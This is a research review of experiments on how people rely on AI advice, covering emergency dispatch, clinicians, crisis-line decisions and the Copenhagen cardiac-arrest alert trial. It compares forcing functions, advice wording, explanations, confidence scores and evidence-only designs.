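In a recent randomized trial, doctors did at least as well when they had the AI from the start as when they first worked out their own answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Some could use a customized version of GPT-4 from the start. The others first worked out their answers with ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted them into the chatbot for a second opinion and could revise them. Graders who didn't know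 who had written each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's judgment first and 82% when they gave their own first. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from about 2 points in favor of deciding first to 8 points against it. The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on just the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient. This was a secondary measure, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

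The trial is weaker evidence against deciding first than it seems. The AI scored 87% on its own and the physicians scored 75% without it, so any workflow that drew them closer to its answers was likely to raise their scores. Unlike Agudo and colleagues, Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so they couldn't measure how often physicians followed it when it was wrong. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4, which probably strengthens the case for showing the AI's answer first on problems like these. That improvement is less relevant to an alert that is wrong most of the time, like the cardiac-arrest alert in the earlier example.

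Agudo and colleagues, however, describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then made a final one. They were less accurate when they saw the algorithm's estimate first or didn't see it at all.

### Second opinions that aren't independent

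A decide-first design can fail because of the software as well as the person, if the person's answer influences the AI's. Everett and colleagues instructed their chatbot to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers. But in a sample of 29 cases where it had received those answers, its diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time. In 29 matched cases where it hadn't received any, its diagnoses overlapped completely with those of physicians working alone only 3% of the time.

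A physician who receives this kind of second opinion may take the chatbot's agreement as confirmation when it has partly repeated what the physician wrote. The same could happen in an emergency center if an assistant based on a language model reads the call-taker's notes before suggesting a category. A fairly simple remedy is to have the software analyze the call before it reads the notes, save its answer, and reveal it after the call-taker has chosen. Telling the model to ignore the notes was not enough in this trial.

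Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgments. This is partly reasonable, since two independent sources that agree are more likely to be right than either one alone. But an operator who decides first and then checks only whether the AI agrees won't catch an error they both made.

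People may also stick to a first judgment despite good advice, as participants did in Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment. Deciding first seems most useful when the operator has evidence the AI lacks, as when a call-taker can hear the caller's breathing but the software has only a transcript.

### Forcing questions and recent failures

Software can also ask operators about the advice instead of hiding it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan of its proposed steps and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both.

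Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Adding the what-if questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Yet participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so again their preferences were a poor guide to what worked. Dispatch software could similarly display a short question about the fact its recommendation depends on. For example, if it recommends a low priority on the assumption that the patient is awake, it could display "Has the caller confirmed that the patient is awake?"

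Other recent results are discouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective for people with a low need for cognition. Assessing violence risk is much closer to police and ambulance work than replacing ingredients is. *Who Does What?* cites other research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

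One possible explanation is that forcing helps only when a closer look can settle the question. In the food experiment, the photo showed which ingredient was the problem, and people without AI found it about half the time. A closer look can't settle whether a psychiatric patient will become violent, and someone who has to think harder about such a case may only find more reasons to agree with the recommendation. If so, an agency should check that operators have independent evidence to consult before adding the extra step, because without it the step delays the decision and is unlikely to improve it.

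### Whether a pause helps by itself

A delay is the easiest forcing function to build because it needs no new questions or buttons. Buçinca and colleagues hoped that people would use the 30-second wait to form their own answer and then compare it with the AI's. But people can look at something else while they wait, and results from studies of delay without AI advice differ on how much it helps.

In *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024) gave 598 people six puzzles of the bat-and-ball type. Some had to wait 60 seconds before entering each answer. The regression results imply that people with the delay got about 49% of the puzzles right, compared with 43% for people with no time rule.

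The gain was statistically significant when the researchers counted every answer separately, but that method treats six answers from one person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. When they compared the number of correct answers per person, the evidence was only marginal (p = 0.06). In an exploratory analysis, men improved and women did not, but other researchers would need to replicate this before anyone based a design on it.

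A larger online comparison, with 3,667 people, tested shorter delays. Participants who had to wait 10 or 20 seconds before answering each of five reasoning problems, with a reminder on the screen to consider their answer carefully, did no better than those who could answer at once. Those who had to explain each answer in at least one sentence did slightly better than the controls, and those who had a short training session on common reasoning errors improved more.

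The two sets of results are compatible if short delays have little effect. With the 10-second rule, participants typically took about 20 seconds per problem, so the rule probably delayed few of them. A minute is longer than many people would otherwise spend on a puzzle, and some may use the extra time to find their mistake. Writing an explanation probably helps because it gives people something specific to do with the time.

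The larger comparison also tested having participants answer within five seconds, then reconsider for at least ten seconds. Their final answers were better than their first ones but no better than those of people who had answered once at their own pace. A similar approach, asking a call-taker for an instant guess before showing the AI's, may therefore achieve little.

None of these participants had advice to evaluate, so the results apply only loosely to operators. When there is advice, the timing of the pause probably matters too. A pause before the advice appears lets the operator consider the evidence without it, whereas disabling the "accept" button afterward leaves the advice on the screen, where it can anchor the operator's judgment.

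### Live calls, control rooms and investigations

During a live call, a fixed wait can cancel the tool's benefit. In the Copenhagen trial, the cardiac-arrest alerts came roughly 20 seconds before dispatchers recognized the arrest themselves, so a 30-second wait would have removed that advantage. A wait that long would also do more harm than good in the earlier worked example.

Asking call-takers to decide first has the same problem with this kind of alert. The alert is most valuable when the call-taker hasn't yet thought of cardiac arrest, and software that waited for the call-taker's conclusion would hold it back in those calls. It makes more sense to show the alert immediately, together with the question about breathing whose answer would confirm or contradict it.

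Choosing a call category is different, because the call-taker has to do it anyway. The software could hide its suggestion until the call-taker has chosen, then show it only if the two differ. This would add no time to calls where they agree, and a disagreement would give the call-taker a natural reason to look again. The software should still interrupt at once if it detects a life-threatening problem.

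Click-to-reveal designs work well for information that operators know they need, such as a protocol for an unusual poison, but poorly for warnings, because an operator who suspects nothing has no reason to click. Shaw and Nave's participants had a chatbot next to every puzzle and often didn't consult it.

In a control room, an analyst who watches dozens of cameras often can't judge a scene before the alert, because the alert is the reason for looking at that camera. The software could instead open the video without its label and prompt the analyst to say what the person is holding before it displays "possible weapon." This would keep the label from shaping what the analyst sees, but it would add a few seconds. The anchoring experiments suggest that this could help, but they didn't use video or working analysts.

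Repetition is a bigger obstacle here. An analyst who answers the same question 200 times a shift will probably learn to type whatever dismisses it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using these measures only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, and using the AI's own uncertainty to help pick those cases. This would save analysts a lot of effort, but they would get no prompt to check the errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

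Investigators usually have the most time, so they can use the most demanding forms of cognitive forcing. Before opening a facial recognition result, a detective could write down what the footage shows, including the person's build, visible tattoos and direction of travel, so that the candidate's photo can't influence the description. The detective could also explain in writing why the match is convincing. This would take too long during a call, but it is practical in an investigation, where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest.

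*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that existing forcing designs still center on the machine's single recommendation, because their explanations cover only that choice. It proposes decision support organized around the person's own hypotheses. In an investigation, the detective would name several possible suspects, and the software would assemble the evidence for and against each, including evidence that a face-match score leaves out, such as an alibi.

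## How the wording and explanation of advice change decisions

Unlike waits and extra questions, changing the wording of a message adds little or no time to a live call. A message can tell the operator what to do, report a risk, give reasons or a confidence score, or list evidence and leave the conclusion to the operator. These choices clearly affect how often people follow advice, but getting people to follow it only when it is right is much harder.

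### Instructions and flags in a mental health crisis

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment closest to emergency work. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the US and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university email lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided each time whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers advised participants to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

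The summaries described the man as either Caucasian or African-American, and some also made clear that he was Muslim. Adam and colleagues varied these details at random, so participants read different descriptions of the man in the same emergency. A baseline group of 210 people received no AI advice. The other 744 saw advice from either a biased or an unbiased language model. The researchers made the biased model by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 2,000 short example sentences until it suggested police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

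Some participants received the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others received it as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favored medical help, the instruction groups saw a recommendation to send it, and the flag groups saw no flag.

Without AI, participants' decisions did not differ significantly by race or religion. With biased instructions, clinicians had 1.54 times the odds of calling the police for an African-American man as for a Caucasian man, and 1.49 times the odds for a Muslim man as for one whose religion the summary didn't mention. For non-experts, the odds ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. With biased flags, none of these differences was significant.

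The next table shows how much a suggestion to involve the police raised the odds that participants called them. A value of 1 means the suggestion had no effect.

| | Instruction, unbiased model | Instruction, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police 30% of the time, an odds ratio of 2.74 raises that to about 54%, and one of 1.57 to about 40%.

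Based on the published confidence intervals, the gap between biased instructions and biased flags in this table is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that flags remove racial disparities is weaker. Among clinicians, the odds ratio for African-American men was 1.54 with biased instructions and 1.12 with biased flags, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance in groups of 80 to 90 people. Adam and colleagues also note that explicitly stating a man's race may not trigger the same prejudice as a name, a voice or an accent, which are the cues a call-taker would usually have.

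### What a flag gives up

An instruction tells the operator how to respond to a call. A flag covers only part of that decision, so the operator still has to consider the rest of the call and choose a response, which may help them stay involved. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a review of its authors' own experiments, concludes that people struggle to stay engaged in a decision when the AI supplies a complete recommendation. Overreliance grew even when people used the AI only in brief sessions spread over a longer period, which is a concern for a tool that operators use on every shift.

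But this can't fully explain the crisis hotline results. Participants knew they should call the police if the man might be violent, so a flag for violence practically implied doing so. The words "you should" may have carried authority of their own. People may also have paid less attention to software that displayed nothing on many calls. The instruction and the flag differed in both respects, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

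The drawback of the softer wording is clearest among the non-experts, who hardly responded to flags from either model. They avoided the biased model's errors by ignoring the software, and an agency would gain nothing from buying a tool that its staff ignore. Clinicians seemed to do better because they gave some weight to the unbiased model's flags and none to the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it called for police so often. But the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline significant by the published intervals, so it is weak evidence that flags help people tell good advice from bad.

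The experiment also had no right answers, because nobody can know which of the fictional men would have become violent. The results therefore don't show how many useful warnings participants missed. In a real emergency, a dispatcher who disregards a correct flag may send a medical crew alone to a man with a weapon.

Descriptive wording doesn't always leave people free to disagree. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw an AI's classification of each patient and decided whether to give a treatment. They struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. The researchers hadn't told them whether the software had been validated, and the physicians probably assumed it had. Operators may make the same assumption about any label on an official screen.

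### When an explanation is worth checking

In most early experiments, explanations didn't help people notice bad advice, although many designers had hoped they would. Overreliance was still very high with the ordinary explanations that Buçinca and colleagues tested on photos of meals. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this happened because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task.

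In one account, a person who receives advice from an AI has three options. Accepting the advice takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. Doing the task alone avoids relying on the AI but may take a lot of effort. Using the explanation to check the advice falls between the two. People weigh the advantages and drawbacks of each option, mostly without being aware of it, and an explanation changes their behavior only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

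Suppose a dispatcher is willing to spend up to ten seconds to avoid the risk of accepting a wrong recommendation. If working out the answer takes a minute, the dispatcher accepts the advice without checking it. An explanation that takes 50 seconds to check does not change that decision, but one that takes five seconds makes checking worthwhile. If the dispatcher could work out the answer in four seconds without an explanation, neither explanation would make much difference.

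Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test this in five online studies with a total of 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The first study, with 340 people, compared showing a highlighted path with giving no explanation. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting had no clear effect on how often people accepted wrong answers. On large mazes, which are slow to solve by eye, the highlighting reduced overreliance. The second study replaced the highlighting with written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace through the maze. Overreliance was higher with these directions than with highlighting, and about the same as with no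 explanation.

The researchers then made the errors obvious by coloring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in this condition accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people tried it, so the true rate may not be zero, but it is probably very low.

These results could mean that people reject errors they can see, without weighing effort. A fourth study, with 114 people, is better evidence for the cost-benefit account because the mazes and explanations stayed the same while the pay changed. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

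Explanations are unusually easy to check in mazes, because a path through a wall is always wrong. Suppose dispatch software explains a high-risk score by citing the patient's age and two earlier calls from the address. That explanation may describe the software's reasons perfectly and still not help the dispatcher judge whether this patient is in danger. An explanation such as "the caller said he is not breathing," with a link to that moment in the recording, is more like the highlighted path, because the dispatcher could discover that it is wrong by listening for a few seconds.

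Some designers leave out part of an explanation so that people have to think through the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this idea in two online studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network of points. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. All received AI suggestions with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the cost-benefit account, since a complete route is easier to verify than one with gaps. An agency therefore has little reason to withhold part of an explanation that makes errors visible.

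### Explanations that mainly persuade

Language models can write a fluent paragraph supporting almost any recommendation, and such a paragraph is closer to the written directions than to the highlighted path. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested such paragraphs with 320 online participants. Each participant made 20 predictions about either whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its own prediction for each case and was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while the other groups also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

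None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation, and somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar, borderline effect. Extremely persuasive explanations had a smaller effect, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

With explanations, people relied more on the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. An exploratory analysis suggests that reliance rose as much on wrong predictions as on right ones, and sometimes more. That would help explain why accuracy didn't improve. The AI was usually right, so an equal increase on both should have raised accuracy slightly, though the experiment could have missed such a small gain. It is therefore still unclear whether explanations do more harm than good here, but there is no sign that they helped.

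People took longest to answer after the extremely persuasive explanations, even though the timer started only when the full text was on the screen. On a live call, the time spent reading would add to this response time.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of a set of difficult questions right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose at each step. The explanations also failed to correct underreliance, since participants would have done much better by accepting every answer from the AI, which had a reported accuracy of about 76%. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions with 48 people, explanations about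 fairness barely changed how often participants agreed with the AI (56.6% with them, 58.9% without).

Pointing people to something they can check seems to help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations from a language model increased reliance on both its right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%.

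### Confidence scores

A confidence score may be the simplest way to tell operators when to check an AI tool's advice. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so that, for example, nine out of ten alerts marked "90%" are real. Many AI models are overconfident. *Learning to Trust* (2026) illustrates the effect with a simulated AI. The best policy was to trust answers scoring above 50% with one set of confidence scores, but above 75% with an overconfident set, even though the AI was right equally often. If a software update changed the scores in this way, an operator who kept using the old cutoff would accept many more errors.

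Even a calibrated score may not improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which people who saw confidence scores accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better overall. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. In the earlier formula, a low score identifies decisions where *e* is high, but checking them is only useful if *c* is high too. If wind drowns out the caller's voice, the speech recognition software may report low confidence, but the call-taker may not be able to hear the address either.

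Confidence displays have improved decisions in some settings. Marusich and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people decided better when they had information about the AI's uncertainty, and *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a medical study in which such information improved diagnosis. Confidence scores probably help most when the operator has evidence that the software lacks.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* covers research in which hedged answers from an AI made people less confident and less likely to accept them, but no more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation in an experiment with about 208 people. The three groups reported similar confidence in their decisions and similar reliance on the AI. People also give more weight to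 the accuracy they have seen from an AI than to its stated confidence, so a confidence score may lose its influence once operators have experience with the tool.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Software can also leave out the recommendation, as in the earlier example of a detective comparing the evidence on several suspects. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* calls this approach evaluative AI. The software may still rule out unlikely options.

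Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled test. They asked 302 online participants to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, such as its age, the software calculated a weight of evidence:

weight = log [P(feature | this price) / P(feature | the other prices)]

For example, if 60% of high-priced houses have a feature and 20% of the others do, the ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. A positive weight is evidence for a high price, and a negative one is evidence against it.

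One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about it, and another saw only that evidence. The evaluative group saw the evidence about all three prices but no answer. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

| | AI's answer with evidence | Evidence about that answer only | Evidence about all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same price as the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
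| Chose a different price when the AI was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities people give and the actual outcomes. The evaluative group had a significantly better score than either of the other two groups, and all three took about 18 minutes.

The benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with showing the AI's answer, the evaluative design reduced overreliance by 20.6 percentage points and increased underreliance by 6.6. If those figures held for a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, then in every 100 decisions people would accept wrong advice about two fewer times and reject correct advice about six more times. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the two effects balance when the tool is wrong about 24% of the time.

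*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI in a test with 375 people in Germany. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. The evaluative group, which had to click buttons to see the evidence, had the worst average Brier score at 0.23 (lower is better). People who saw only a recommendation scored 0.17 and those with no AI scored 0.20, but the differences were not significant. The evaluative group took about 52 seconds per decision, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation.

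The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Kornowicz's AI was wrong in about a quarter of cases, which is close to the break-even rate in the house-price experiment. People also had to ask for the evidence, and only 63% opened it in every round. When participants described how they had decided, the evaluative group mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the person, compared with 3.1 in the group without AI. So the design doesn't seem to have made people think harder about the case.

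Listing several options can make people more likely to follow wrong advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, some physicians received a list of possible diagnoses from a language model, while others received its standard answer. When the model's top diagnosis was wrong, physicians who saw the list followed it in 63% to 80% of their answers, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw the standard answer. A ranked list still contains a recommendation, and seeing the alternatives may make the first entry look more carefully considered. Software meant to leave the choice open should probably avoid ranking the options and include evidence against each one.

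Experts may also use evidence this way when no one calls it evaluative AI. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running clinical case study, describes clinicians who used graphs to examine an AI's highlighted predictions one by one and compare them with their own assessments. To do this, a person needs an assessment of their own. A specialist reviewing a patient usually has one, but a call-taker 20 seconds into a call may not.

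### One dispatch message in three versions

In an invented example, a woman calls to report that her brother is shouting and not making sense, and adds, "The wife's in the kitchen with him." The software transcribes "wife's" as "knife's" and classifies the call as needing police.

| Version | Message on the dispatcher's screen |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Send police to this call. |
| Flag | Flagged for risk of violence. |
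| Evidence list | For violence: "The knife's in the kitchen with him" (play 0:42). Against violence: caller says he has never hurt anyone (play 1:10). |

Based on the results from Adam and colleagues, the instruction would lead the most dispatchers to send police, and it doesn't indicate what to check. Fewer would send police with the flag, which is better for this man. But if he really had a knife, more dispatchers would send the medical crew alone with the flag than with the instruction.

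With the evidence list, a dispatcher can play a few seconds of the recording and hear the mistake. The maze experiments suggest that many would, because this is much quicker than replaying the whole call. The list would probably also lead some dispatchers to reject correct warnings, as it did in the house-price experiment.

The list could also make the error more convincing to a dispatcher who reads it without playing the clip, because a quotation about a knife is more vivid than a flag. Le and colleagues saw something similar in a follow-up study that asked participants to explain their choices. For one house, all the evidence shown for a medium price was positive and every participant chose medium, but the house was in the high price range. More than a third of Kornowicz's evaluative group skipped the evidence at least once when they had to click to see it, so it might be better for the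 dispatch software to play the clip automatically once the call-taker has stopped talking.

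## False alarms and ignored alerts in emergency dispatch

Most of the experiments so far were about people who follow bad advice. In the best-known trial with working dispatchers, every alert in the main results was correct, but the alerts made almost no difference to how many emergencies the dispatchers recognized.

### The Copenhagen trial

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested cardiac-arrest alerts at Copenhagen's emergency medical center, which serves 1.8 million people. The center's dispatchers, about 70% of them nurses and the rest paramedics, talk to callers themselves and coach them through CPR. Speed matters because a patient in arrest is unlikely to survive after 15 minutes without CPR, according to *To explain or not to explain?*, which discusses the same software.

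The software transcribed each call live and, once a second, calculated from the words so far the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability passed a preset threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen without an explanation. Dispatchers could ignore the alert and carry on working. If they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

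The trial covered calls from September 2018 through December 2019. Each time the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. A blank screen could therefore mean either that the software had detected nothing or that an alert had been hidden.

The center received 226,130 calls in those 16 months, but the software processed only 169,049 because the servers were too small for the load. The software flagged 5,847 of these, of which 5,242 were eligible for the trial. Blomberg and colleagues then removed the false alerts and several other kinds of calls, such as those where someone had started CPR before calling, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

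| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = 0.15 for recognition). In the alert group, dispatchers recognized an arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, on average. In the other group, they recognized it 22 seconds after the hidden alert would have appeared, so seeing the alert seems to have saved very little time. If dispatchers had acted on every alert as soon as it appeared, they would have recognized the 22 arrests they missed in the alert group, and they would have recognized the other 296 about 20 seconds sooner.

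### Why four out of five alerts were false

Dispatchers had a good reason to be wary, because most of the alerts they saw were false. As in the earlier example of 10,000 calls, the reason was that cardiac arrests are rare. The 169,049 calls included 1,110 arrests, or about one in 152:

- The software's sensitivity was 85.0%, so it flagged about 944 of the 1,110 arrests.
- Its specificity was 97.4%, so it also flagged 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, or about 4,366.
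- The positive predictive value was therefore 944 / (944 + 4,366), or 17.8%.

The trial's own count of 5,847 flagged calls is somewhat higher than the total here, and would put the value closer to 16%.

An alert can be informative even if it is usually false. Before the alert, the odds of a cardiac arrest were about 1 to 151. An alert multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate (0.85 / 0.026, or about 33), which raises them to roughly 1 to 4.6. A dispatcher who dismisses the alert because it is "usually wrong" ignores that this patient is far more likely than the average patient to be in cardiac arrest.

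The next table shows how the result would change with a different mix of calls or a more specific tool. Sensitivity is 85% in every row, and only the Copenhagen row uses real figures.

| Setting | Arrests per 10,000 calls | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line that also takes police and fire calls | 20 | 97.4% | 17 | 259 | 6% |
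| Copenhagen | 66 | 97.4% | 56 | 258 | 18% |
| Copenhagen's calls, more specific tool | 66 | 99.4% | 56 | 60 | 48% |

An agency that buys a tool because of its sensitivity and specificity elsewhere could therefore find that a much smaller share of its alerts are real. A small difference in specificity can also produce many more false alarms. The Copenhagen dispatchers had a specificity of 99.6%, only 2.2 points above the software's, but the software raised more than six times as many false alarms. When the dispatchers themselves suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time.

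Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after seeing too many false or unimportant ones. It is a well-known problem in hospitals, and Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, give it as a reason to limit false alerts in dispatch. The Copenhagen trial displayed only about five alerts a day across the whole center, about one of them real, so the number of alerts probably doesn't explain what happened there. Some dispatchers may have gone several shifts without seeing any. They could still have learned that the alerts were unreliable, or had too little practice to know what to do with them.

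The number of alerts could become a problem if a center adds them for strokes, heart attacks, overdoses and other emergencies. Ten alerts that each wrongly flag 2.6% of calls would together produce at least one false alert on about 23% of calls, assuming their errors are independent. Each tool might look acceptable when tested alone, so the agency would need to count the alerts from all of them.

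### What the trial could not detect

Blomberg and colleagues removed the false alerts after randomization, which limited their main comparison to calls where the software was right. The comparison could therefore detect underreliance but not overreliance. If the alerts had led dispatchers to start CPR on dozens of patients who had only fainted, the main results would look the same.

The trial showed dispatchers 2,122 false alerts and hid another 2,161. Comparing how dispatchers handled these two sets of calls would have shown whether false alerts misled them, but the paper reports the responses only for both sets combined.

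The trial also randomized only calls that triggered an alert, so it can't show whether having the software made dispatchers less vigilant. The software missed about 15% of cardiac arrests, and a dispatcher who assumes that no alert means no arrest might take longer to recognize those.

Even as a test of underreliance, the trial was limited because dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5% of the cardiac arrests. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of alerts on recognition, from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better. The results are therefore compatible with a benefit that would matter in a large city.

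The baseline was high partly because the trial included only arrests that the software had detected. Dispatchers recognized 77.5% of all arrests. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) reports that dispatchers and the software missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer. A 2023 analysis of the Danish software's errors, described by Lee and colleagues, found that the software often missed arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or faced a language barrier. Dispatchers most need help with these calls, which would be hard for a person too.

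The same dispatchers also handled both groups of calls, which may have hidden some of the benefit. If the alerts taught them to recognize arrests sooner, they would have improved on calls without alerts too. The trial measured recognition, not survival. Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in only about two-thirds of the confirmed arrests, so recognizing 22 more would probably have meant coaching about 15 more callers.

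### Whether the dispatchers were careless

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, but their figures also support a more favorable reading than carelessness. Across both groups, dispatchers failed to recognize 54 cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, while the software raised 4,283 false alerts. The dispatchers' specificity implies that they wrongly suspected an arrest in only about 680 calls, so they must have judged at least 3,600 of the falsely flagged calls correctly.

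So when the software suspected an arrest and the dispatcher did not, the dispatcher was right about 98.5% of the time. This is a rough estimate, and the alert was hidden in half of these calls, but it suggests that an alert is much less likely to be real if an experienced dispatcher has listened to the whole call and disagrees. The 17.8% figure applies only to someone who knows nothing about the call except that there was an alert.

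The other 1.5% were people whose hearts had stopped, so whether it is reasonable to disregard the alerts depends on what else the dispatcher could do. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that obeying every alert would have added 1,519 ambulance dispatches with lights and sirens to the existing 56,449, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest recognized. The number isn't higher because about two-thirds of the falsely flagged calls already got the full cardiac-arrest response, presumably because many of those patients were seriously ill in other ways.

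A city with ambulances to spare might accept 28 extra dispatches to reach one more patient in cardiac arrest. In a city where patients already wait for ambulances, the same policy could delay care for someone having a stroke. The physician-staffed vehicles are also a concern because a center usually has fewer of them.

Checking an alert is much less burdensome than obeying it. Under the earlier cost-of-checking formula, a question that takes a few seconds can be worthwhile even if it rarely changes the decision, because untreated cardiac arrest is so harmful. People in cardiac arrest sometimes gasp, and a caller may describe this as breathing, so asking the caller to report each breath aloud is a stronger check than asking whether the patient is breathing.

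Dispatchers who refused to send an ambulance on the alert alone were therefore acting reasonably, but those who dismissed it without asking anything took a risk they could easily have reduced by asking questions. The trial's results don't show how many dispatchers did each. Hildt notes that no study has examined why dispatchers disregarded the alerts, and suggests that plausible reasons include poor training, lack of trust, the lack of an explanation for the alerts, and the number of false alerts.

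### Changing the threshold, the timing or the training

The simplest way to reduce false alerts is to raise the probability threshold at which the software gives one. This would also remove some true alerts, those for less obvious arrests, which dispatchers are probably more likely to miss. An alert that appeared only when a caller said "he's not breathing and he's turning blue" would nearly always be right, but it would give the dispatcher no new information. Making half of the Copenhagen alerts real without losing sensitivity would take a better model, with a specificity of about 99.4%.

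Software could instead use two thresholds. It could recommend sending the full response immediately when a call scores above the higher one, and display a question for the dispatcher to ask the caller when the score falls between the two. Dispatchers would then check more of the uncertain cases and send fewer unnecessary ambulances.

If a dispatcher would recognize a cardiac arrest anyway, an alert can only save time. Lee and colleagues describe a retrospective study by Byrsell and colleagues in which software recognized arrests after a median of 72 seconds and dispatchers after 94. A check that takes 10 seconds uses up about half of that lead. An alert for an arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise miss is valuable even two minutes into the call, so a second reminder could help if the estimated probability of arrest stays high and the dispatcher has chosen another category.

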